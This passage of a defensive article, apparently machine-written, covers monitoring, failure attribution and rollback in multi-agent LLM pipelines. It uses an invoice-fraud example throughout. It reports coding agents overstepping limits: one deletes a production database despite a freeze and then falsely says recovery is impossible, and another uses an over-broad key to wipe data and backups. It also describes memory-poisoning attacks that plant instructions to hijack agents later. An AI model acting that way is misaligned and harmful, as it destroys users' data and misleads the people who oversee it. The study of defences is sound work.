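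In the same study, 60.7% of the errors survived without any checks, 58.4% with a single check at the end, and 16.2% with checks at every hand-off. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of checking early, because no agent came after the final check to correct what it found. A company that held back every flagged report would gain much more from a final check.

### Where to put one check, or two

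An early check finds more of the compromises already present, but it can't find those that enter later. In the invoice pipeline, for example, a tampered component in the bookkeeper would enter after the reader has finished.

Let *q* be the share of compromises that enter after stage 1. If the detection rates for factual errors also applied to compromises, one check at stage 1 would catch 97.7% of those already present, or 0.977(1 − *q*) of the total. One check at stage 4 would catch 76.3% of them all, assuming that it catches later entries as well as earlier ones. The early check is better when

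0.977(1 − *q*) > 0.763

which means that *q* is below about 22%.

With GPT-4o's rates alone, the limit is about 29%. But the late check may catch a larger share of recent entries, since they have passed through fewer hand-offs. If it caught 97.7% of those entries, the limit would fall to about 18%.

The calculation also gives every detection the same value, even one that comes after the payment, so the company should compare a check at the reader with one just before the payment. Most companies will have seen too few compromises to estimate *q* well. A pipeline that takes in thousands of emails and rarely changes its software probably has a low *q*, but one whose agents install new components every day may not.

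Checks at stages 1 and 4 can cover both compromises that enter at stage 1 and those that enter later. In the study, the instruments missed 2.3% of the errors at stage 1 but found all of those later. By the paper's count, which covers 344 of the 346 figures, no error was missed at both stages 1 and 4. If 22% of compromises entered after stage 1, the two checks together would catch about 95%, compared with 76% for either one alone.

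The benefit depends on whether the checks miss different errors. The next table compares the share of errors that two checks both missed with the share they would both have missed if their misses were independent.

| Stages checked | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 4 | 0.5% | 0% |
| 2 and 3 | 3.7% | 12% |
| 3 and 4 | 5.6% | 20% |

Checking at both stages 3 and 4 was only slightly better than checking at one of them. An error that the Writer had hidden in the story usually stayed hidden after the Reviewer's edits.

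The experiment with checks at every hand-off had the same problem. Its three checks all used the same program to look for the same numbers, and they missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the errors. If they had missed errors independently, about 10.6% would have got past all three, but 23.1% did. The first check alone found 75.4% of the errors, and adding the other two raised this only to 76.9%.

At the invoice company, checks on the supplier's email and the payment would both fail if they relied on the supplier file after the bookkeeper had changed it. The payment check would be more useful if it used different evidence, such as the account the company paid last month.

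### Compromises that wait in memory

An early check may also fail because the compromise has no effect yet. Suppose the reader saves a false note about where to send payment for a supplier's annual contract. The pipeline might process the supplier's other invoices normally for eleven months, until the payer receives the annual invoice and follows the note.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that one person may plant such a note and another may trigger it. The trigger can be an ordinary message. The annual invoice in this example is genuine, and a pipeline without the false note would pay it correctly, so a monitor that examines only the invoice would find nothing wrong.

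In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked planted instructions through five memory systems. They added one instruction to a tool result in an agent's first task, then let the agent continue with other tasks. The next table shows how often GPT-5.6 Luna followed instructions that an AI model had refined for each memory system.

| Memory system | Followed during the first task | Followed in at least one later task |
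| --- | --- | --- |
| A-MEM | 19% of runs | 71% of runs |
| Graphiti | 4% | 30% |
| Letta | 26% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 10% | 40% |
| Memora | 25% | 67% |

The later figures are higher partly because each run had several later tasks, which gave the agent more chances to follow the instruction. Even so, a monitor that watched only the agent's behaviour during the first task would have missed most of these compromises.

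In longer runs of up to 60 tasks, the effect usually faded as the agent accumulated other memories, but not with Letta, where the agent still followed the instruction in about 15% of tasks more than 30 tasks later. When the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, the instruction influenced later tasks in four of the five systems, though less often, and had no effect on later tasks in Letta. How long after a compromise the agent can still act on it therefore depends heavily on the memory system and what else it contains.

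*Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that outside content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store false memories about a user, which could influence later conversations.

Defenders can check a note when an agent writes it, retrieves it, or is about to act on it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested checks on notes as they were written, using 1,227 cases. Checking for consistency with existing records reduced the success rate of plainly harmful notes from 45% to 5%. For notes that mattered only in a particular situation, it reduced the rate from 77% to 28%, and combining several defences reduced it to 14%.

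Some attacks spread false information over several notes that each look reasonable. One note might state that the supplier has two accounts, another might state that it prefers the newer one, and a third might give that account's number. The consistency check reduced the success rate of such attacks from 52% to 23%. The agents sometimes failed to retrieve all the notes together, which also limited these attacks.

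Signing each note so that outsiders can't add their own doesn't solve the problem. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) explains that the agent may itself store the false note through its normal, authorised route, in which case the signature is genuine.

Checking at retrieval is more promising because the monitor can compare the note with the current task. *DriftGuard* (2026) estimates how much each retrieved memory contributes to a harmful change in behaviour. One way to do this is to remove each memory in turn and rerun the task, which takes twenty extra runs if the agent retrieves twenty memories. That many runs would be practical for an annual contract, but probably not for every invoice.

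Dormant notes also change the calculation of where to place a check. The annual invoice is clean when the reader opens it, and the false information enters when the payer retrieves it from memory. The compromise counts as a late entry for that run, even though it reached the company through an email eleven months earlier. The more a pipeline relies on memory, the stronger the case for a check just before the payment.

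### Finding the faulty step afterwards

When a supplier reports a missing payment, the company knows something went wrong at the payer. But *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a failure visible at one step may only be the result of an earlier error. Investigators need to find the original step to learn how the compromise entered, and staff need it to decide what to repair.

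Zhang and colleagues created the Who&When benchmark in 2025 to test whether a model can find where a multi-agent run went wrong. The benchmark contains logs of failed runs, and the model has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step at which a correction would have turned the failure into a success. *StepFinder* (2026) credits Who&When with formally introducing this problem.

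The 2025 methods differ mainly in how they present the log to the model. One provides the whole log at once, another goes through it step by step, and a third has the model repeatedly choose which half contains the error.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines how each agent used the information it received. In one example, a program correctly finds that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads Braintree as Quincy, and the mistake reaches the final answer. Tracing the answer back to the program would make it look responsible.

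BLADE therefore works in three stages:

1. For each step, a model estimates which earlier steps it relied on.
2. The model examines up to two of those sources and judges whether the agent used them correctly, introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one.
3. The model reads the whole log together with these findings and chooses the decisive step. It may choose any step, including one without a finding.

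Guo and colleagues ran BLADE and the older methods with the same model on 1,228 failed runs. Some failures had occurred naturally, and researchers had caused the others by inserting an error.

| Failed runs | Origin of the errors | Exact step found by the best 2025 method | Exact step found by BLADE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When, hand-crafted systems | Natural | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, generated systems | Natural | 50.0% | 54.0% |
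| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | Inserted | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | Inserted | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | Inserted | 54.3% | 65.4% |

BLADE matched or beat every other method on each of the five sets, though the best of the 2025 methods tied with it on two. Finding the responsible agent was somewhat easier than finding the step, with an accuracy of 59–84%. Analyzing all 1,228 runs cost about $1.90, so a company could afford to use BLADE on every suspicious run. An investigator would still have to check the result, because on naturally occurring failures BLADE named the wrong step about half the time or more.

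The higher scores on inserted errors may not carry over to real incidents, because inserting an error can leave other clues. In 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs, one field in the log revealed the inserted step. Guo and colleagues removed such fields before testing.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found subtler clues in two other systems from Who&When Pro. A simple word-based classifier that read each step's reasoning separately found 95–100% of the faulty steps. In one system, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped after the inserted error. Models trained on that system's answers scored nearly 100%, but lost 31–99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. General models without this training, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, scored only 56–59% but lost at most nine points.

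*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends comparing each method with rules that don't use the log's contents, such as always attributing the failure to the last step. If most errors in a benchmark occur at the last step, that rule will score well without using any evidence of what happened.

These benchmarks also start with a run already known to have failed, but a successful attack may leave no sign of failure. In 81% of the attacks that Liu and colleagues collected, the agent still completed the user's task. Someone would first have to notice the harm, as the supplier does when its money doesn't arrive.

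When a compromise is in memory, investigators can test a suspected cause by removing it and running the task again. When Gao and colleagues removed the notes they had planted, 89–96% of the harmful responses became harmless. They knew which notes to remove, but an investigator would have to find them first.

There may also be copies of the original note. In Yang and colleagues' tests with refined instructions, agents often wrote the instruction into new memories as they worked. Of the later tasks that retrieved planted content, 37–63% retrieved at least one of these newer copies, depending on the memory system. If investigators at the invoice company traced the fraud only to the supplier file, they would leave any such copies in place.

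## What can be undone after an agent has acted

Once the invoice company has traced the fraud, staff have to repair what the agents did. They can undo some of it by rollback, which returns systems, data and the agents' memory to a state from before the compromise. Where rollback isn't possible, they may be able to take a compensating action, which offsets the original one, as a refund offsets a payment. In a 2026 business survey cited in *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), 79% of respondents had reversed something an agent did.

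### Sorting the invoice steps

The last row of this table isn't part of the invoice fraud, but a hijacked agent with access to email could do it.

| Action | How staff can undo it | What may remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reader passes on a false account number | Rollback: discard the output | Anything other agents did with it |
| The reader saves a false note | Rollback, if the memory keeps old versions | Newer notes based on the false one |
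| The checker approves the invoice | Rollback: withdraw the approval | Payments that relied on it |
| The bookkeeper overwrites the supplier's account | Rollback: restore the old record | Nothing, if staff have a clean copy |
| The bookkeeper enters the invoice in the ledger | Compensation: add a reversing entry | Both entries, which auditors will want to see |
| The payer sends the money | Compensation: recall the payment or ask for it back | Fees, or the whole loss |
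| An agent emails the suppliers' bank details to an outsider | Neither | The outsider's copy |

The same type of action can belong in different classes. A payment to the wrong recipient is easy to compensate for if the recipient is an honest supplier, but it is probably irreversible if the recipient is a fraudster who has already withdrawn the money.

Preparation can also change how far an action can be undone. Deleting an email is irreversible unless the software saves a copy first. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore has companies classify actions as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable before agents run, and requires explicit authorisation for the non-compensable ones.

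### Snapshots, transactions, sagas and delayed release

A snapshot records the state of a set of files, or of a whole machine, at one moment. In a copy-on-write system, the snapshot and the live files share the same data at first. When a program changes something, the system writes the new version elsewhere and keeps the old one for the snapshot. Storage therefore grows with the amount of change, so a company can take snapshots often. A snapshot from 09:00 would still contain the supplier's real account after the bookkeeper overwrote it at 09:01.

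A database transaction groups several changes so that they all take effect or none do. The bookkeeper could open a transaction, write the new account number and wait for a check. If the check passed, the database would commit the change, making it permanent and visible to the other agents. If the check failed, the database would discard the change, and the payer would never see the false number. But an open transaction can make other users of the same records wait, which is acceptable for a one-second check but not for a clerk's forty-minute phone call.

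Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas in 1987 for work that takes too long for one transaction. A saga splits the work into steps *T₁*, *T₂*, …, *Tₙ*, each of which takes effect immediately and has its own compensating action *C₁*, *C₂*, …, *Cₙ*. If step *Tⱼ* fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order:

*Cⱼ₋₁*, …, *C₂*, *C₁*

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses the example of booking a trip. If the software has booked a flight and a hotel but can't get a train ticket, it cancels the hotel first and then the flight, because later steps often depend on earlier ones.

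Sagas have two weaknesses in a case like the invoice fraud. Other agents can see and use each step's result before the software compensates for it. The compensating actions also start only when a step fails. In the fraud, the bank accepted the payment, so the saga would have finished normally and someone would have had to trigger the compensation later.

The payment hold described earlier is an example of delayed release. While a message or payment waits in the queue, staff can cancel it without the bank's help. Delayed release addresses what computer scientists call the output commit problem, which is that a system can restore its own state but not that of the outside world. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this problem as the basic limit on restoring agents.

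### Undo systems built for agents

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting agents act first and having people judge the results, which is often easier than judging a plan or code. This requires a way to undo bad results, so developers can supply a reversal for each action, or a language model can propose one. The software can test proposed reversals of file and database changes on a small copy of the data. For actions that can't be reversed, such as sending an email, it limits what the agent can access. The paper describes a design and reports no recovery rates.

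SagaLLM applied sagas to groups of agents in 2025. Chang and Geng tested it on four planning problems, including a family dinner disrupted by a delayed flight. Claude 3.7 alone produced a new schedule that left the oven unattended, although the instructions forbade this. SagaLLM returned to the last saved state and planned again with all the constraints. The tests covered replanning but involved no real bookings, so they don't show how often a compensating action succeeds when an airline or hotel has to cooperate.

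STRATUS, which Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe in *STRATUS*, repairs failures in cloud services and works on live software. It proceeds in four steps:

1. It records the state of the service.
2. It runs up to 20 commands and stores what it needs to reverse each one.
3. It scores the severity of the failure again, counting alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines.
4. It keeps the changes if severity hasn't risen. Otherwise, it reverses the commands, starting with the latest.

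In one example, a repair raises severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, a faulty software version raises severity from 15 to 30, and STRATUS undoes the change, returning severity to 15. STRATUS refuses commands that cannot be undone and replaces some deletions with moves to backup storage. On two sets of test problems, it succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents.

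This design works only if harm shows up in the severity score. A false account number doesn't trigger an alert or break a machine, so a similar system in the invoice pipeline would leave the change in place.

The best measurements of rollback itself come from *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The system it describes saves the agent's files and conversation each time the model makes a decision. A stuck agent can choose an earlier point and continue from there, with a summary of what it learned from the failed attempt. The team tested the system on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that the agent couldn't see in advance. The next table gives the results with GPT-5.4.

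| Version | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| No rollback | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
| Without the summary | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Restoring the conversation but not the files was worse than no rollback. The agent presumably continued as if it had never made its later changes, which were still in the files.

The team also took 50 runs that had failed without rollback and continued each one from identical copies, once with AgentRewind and once without it. With AgentRewind, 30% succeeded, compared with 8% without it.

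Like Dubey's repair experiment, these tests dealt with mistakes, and AgentRewind may be less suitable after a hijacking. In the tests, an outside program checked the agent's work and alerted it to failures, but a hijacked agent may have no reason to ask for a rollback. The compromised agent also writes the summary, which could carry the attacker's instruction into the restored run. A company would do better to restore the agent without a summary, or to have someone else write it.

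AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's workspace. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends rollback to outside services. It takes snapshots of local files and running programs, and records a compensating action whenever the agent changes something on a supported service. For a database, it saves the original rows in the same transaction that changes them. A rollback then restores the snapshot and runs the compensating actions. Planarian made system and database administration tasks only 1–3% slower, so slowdown is no longer a strong reason to do without rollback. It still can't reverse a payment if the bank offers no way to reverse it.

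*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) retries an action after a temporary error, then asks a model for an alternative, and runs compensating actions only if both fail. *POLAR* (2026) works out the recovery sequence before anyone approves the action. A clerk at the invoice company could then see that restoring the old record would reverse a change to the supplier file, but that reversing a payment would depend on the bank.

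There is little evidence on how well recovery works after a compromise. *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey, found that only 27 of 435 works dealt with recovery. None of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeds after corruption, how much state it loses or what resources it requires.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give a reason to expect less from rollback than AgentRewind's results suggest. They used an AI model to analyze the logs of 95 failed runs, and it judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the other four, the error had spread to state that the agents shared. The team didn't check these judgments by rerunning the tasks with rollback, but if the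 proportions are roughly right, staff usually need to find and remove the cause before they restart an agent.

### How long to keep copies

A rollback needs a copy from before the compromise. Let *K* be how long the company keeps each copy, *D* the dwell time, and *R* the time from the alert until someone stops the system from deleting old copies. Every copy made before the compromise is older than *D* + *R* by then, so a clean one can exist only if

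*K* > *D* + *R*

The newest clean copy may also predate the compromise by up to one copying interval, *I*. To be sure of still having that copy, the company needs *K* ≥ *D* + *R* + *I*. If it makes daily copies, keeps them for seven days and reacts within a day, it is sure to have a clean copy only when dwell time is five days or less.

The median dwell time in Google Cloud's 2025 investigations was 14 days, so at least half of those intrusions lasted 14 days or more. Seven days of copies would have contained nothing from before those intrusions, or from before any detected between the seventh and fourteenth days, and so would have failed in more than half of cases. Google Cloud's other figures, given earlier, allow a more exact estimate.

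| How long the company keeps copies | Share of 2025 intrusions that lasted longer |
| --- | --- |
| 7 days | 58.5% |
| 14 days | About 50% |
| 30 days | About 38% |
| 6 months | 11.6% |

Undetected intrusions could make the real shares higher. But an intruder may change nothing for the first ten days, and copies from those days would then still contain correct data. The copies may also contain the intruder's hidden programs and spare accounts, so staff could take the data from them but shouldn't restore the whole system.

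These intrusions were in ordinary networks. An agent pipeline with good monitors may need copies going back only a few hours for most compromises, but a false note about an annual contract could stay in memory for eleven months before it has any effect. Long retention needn't be expensive, since keeping daily copies for a week, weekly copies for three months and monthly copies for a year takes about 32 copies instead of 365. The copies also need to be out of the attacker's reach, because ransomware groups delete backups when they can.

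Some agent software limits the number of copies instead of their age. Wu and colleagues report that the agent system Hermes by default keeps at most 20 checkpoints, or saved states, per project. If the invoice pipeline made one checkpoint per invoice, 20 would cover only 40 minutes. The last clean checkpoint would still exist at the 09:30 alert, but it would be deleted before the clerk decided to stop the pipeline at 10:10. Any alert should therefore automatically pause the deletion of old copies, which would use only a little extra storage if the alarm were false.

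If the supplier takes three weeks to report the missing money, the pipeline may have processed 3,600 more invoices in that time, assuming it runs eight hours each working day. Staff would do better to look up the old account number in the copy and correct that one record than to restore the whole copy.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Wu and colleagues compared what five agent systems restore.

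| System | What it restores |
| --- | --- |
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results and progress through the workflow |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs and the agents' memory |
| Hermes | Project files and the latest turn of the conversation |
| Cline | Project files, the task history or both |
| E2B | A sandbox's files and running programs |

None of them restores an outside service such as a bank, mailbox or customer database. They can also restore different parts of the system to different points in time. Suppose an agent repairs a file, tests it and records that the test passed. If someone then restores the old file but not the agent's history, the agent may release the faulty file because its history still contains the genuine test result for the repaired file, which no longer exists.

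Restoring an old state can also bring back information that is no longer correct. An agent might use an employee list from before someone left the company and send that person a confidential document. After a rollback, the agent has to check permissions, recipients and approvals again.

New accounts and keys often survive a rollback because they exist on another service. If an agent requests a key and then crashes, the rollback may erase its only record of the request. The agent then requests another key, and the first stays active with no one managing it. An attacker's copy of a key also survives, as OpenAI found when agents regained access to its package server with a key stolen six days earlier.

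Messages cause a similar problem because if staff restore the reader but not the payer, the payer may still have the false account number in its conversation or memory. Wang and colleagues found that in 43 of the 95 runs, errors had spread across at least three kinds of state, such as an agent's plan, its messages to other agents and the files it changed.

People and programs may also have used the corrupted result in further work. The invoice company's cash forecast might include the fraudulent payments, and a manager might have postponed other bills because of it. Restoring a snapshot of the pipeline will not reverse that decision. Staff need to list everything the agents wrote, sent or created after the compromise and find out who used it. Arthur's *Incident Response and Forensics for AI Agent Security Events* (2026) recommends using user and session identifiers to find every interaction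 the agent touched, because the reported one is rarely the only one affected.

### Why a restored agent may pay twice

Suppose a manager approves a genuine invoice and the pipeline saves a checkpoint. The payer then sends the money to the supplier but crashes before recording the payment. The pipeline restores the checkpoint as designed, but the payer now finds an approved invoice with no record of payment, so it pays the supplier again.

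Payment services prevent this with unique request numbers, also called idempotency keys. The process works like this:

1. The company's software gives the payment a number and stores it where a rollback can't erase it.
2. The payer includes the number in its order to the bank.
3. The bank makes the payment and saves the result under that number.
4. If another order arrives with the same number, the bank returns the saved result and sends no money.

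This fails if the language model makes up the number, because it may make up a different one after the restore. Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, running on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that recognised repeated numbers. All ten runs that restored a checkpoint made a duplicate payment, while none of the ten without a restore did. Someone who could make the agent crash after a payment might use this to cause a duplicate. The team surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guarantees an outside action will happen only once.

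Calculating the number from the text of the order isn't reliable either, since a model may word the same order differently the second time. The company can instead base the number on something fixed, such as the supplier's invoice number. But after the fraud, the bank would then treat the payment to the real supplier as a repeat of the fraudulent one, so a clerk would have to authorise a new number for the real payment.

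One-time approvals need similar protection. A rollback may restore an approval that the agent has already used. In two tests by Zheng and colleagues, a service that checked only the approval's signature accepted it again. When the service kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every repeat.

Zheng and colleagues also propose ACRFence, a program that would keep a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a second model would compare each new action with the log. If the action had the same purpose as an earlier one, ACRFence would return the earlier result without repeating the action. If the recipient or amount had changed, ACRFence would block the action until someone explicitly chose to start a new branch of work. The team hasn't yet built or tested ACRFence, and the second model could misjudge whether two actions are the same.

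### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs the business-software community SaaStr. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that Replit had called a rollback "impossible in this case" and said all versions of the database were gone. He then found that "the rollback did work".

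Fortune (2025) instead reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, but in both accounts the agent was wrong. The Stack quotes Replit documentation stating that a rollback includes database changes. The agent may have invented its answer or not known about the feature. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development and production databases.

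If Lemkin had believed the agent, the data might have stayed lost even though a working copy existed. Incident responders should therefore check recovery options directly with the platform or its provider rather than rely on the agent that caused the damage.

The April 2026 deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was harder to repair. The company's founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent deleted the production database and its backups in 9 seconds with a single request to Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

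TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. Railway didn't ask for confirmation before deleting the volume, and the agent had found a key with much broader permissions than its task required. The newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old, according to Crane in Global Community Weekly's *AI Agent Deletes Startup’s Database In 9 Seconds, Founder Says*.

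A separate login for the backups would have protected them, and so would a waiting period before Railway permanently erased a volume. Keeping the backups for longer wouldn't have helped, because one request could delete them all. Faster detection wouldn't have helped either, since nobody can respond to an alert within nine seconds.

ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped PocketOS restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion. Some copy must therefore have survived where neither the agent nor PocketOS could reach it. Before the restoration, PocketOS had started rebuilding its records by hand, and it took 30 hours to get the business running again.
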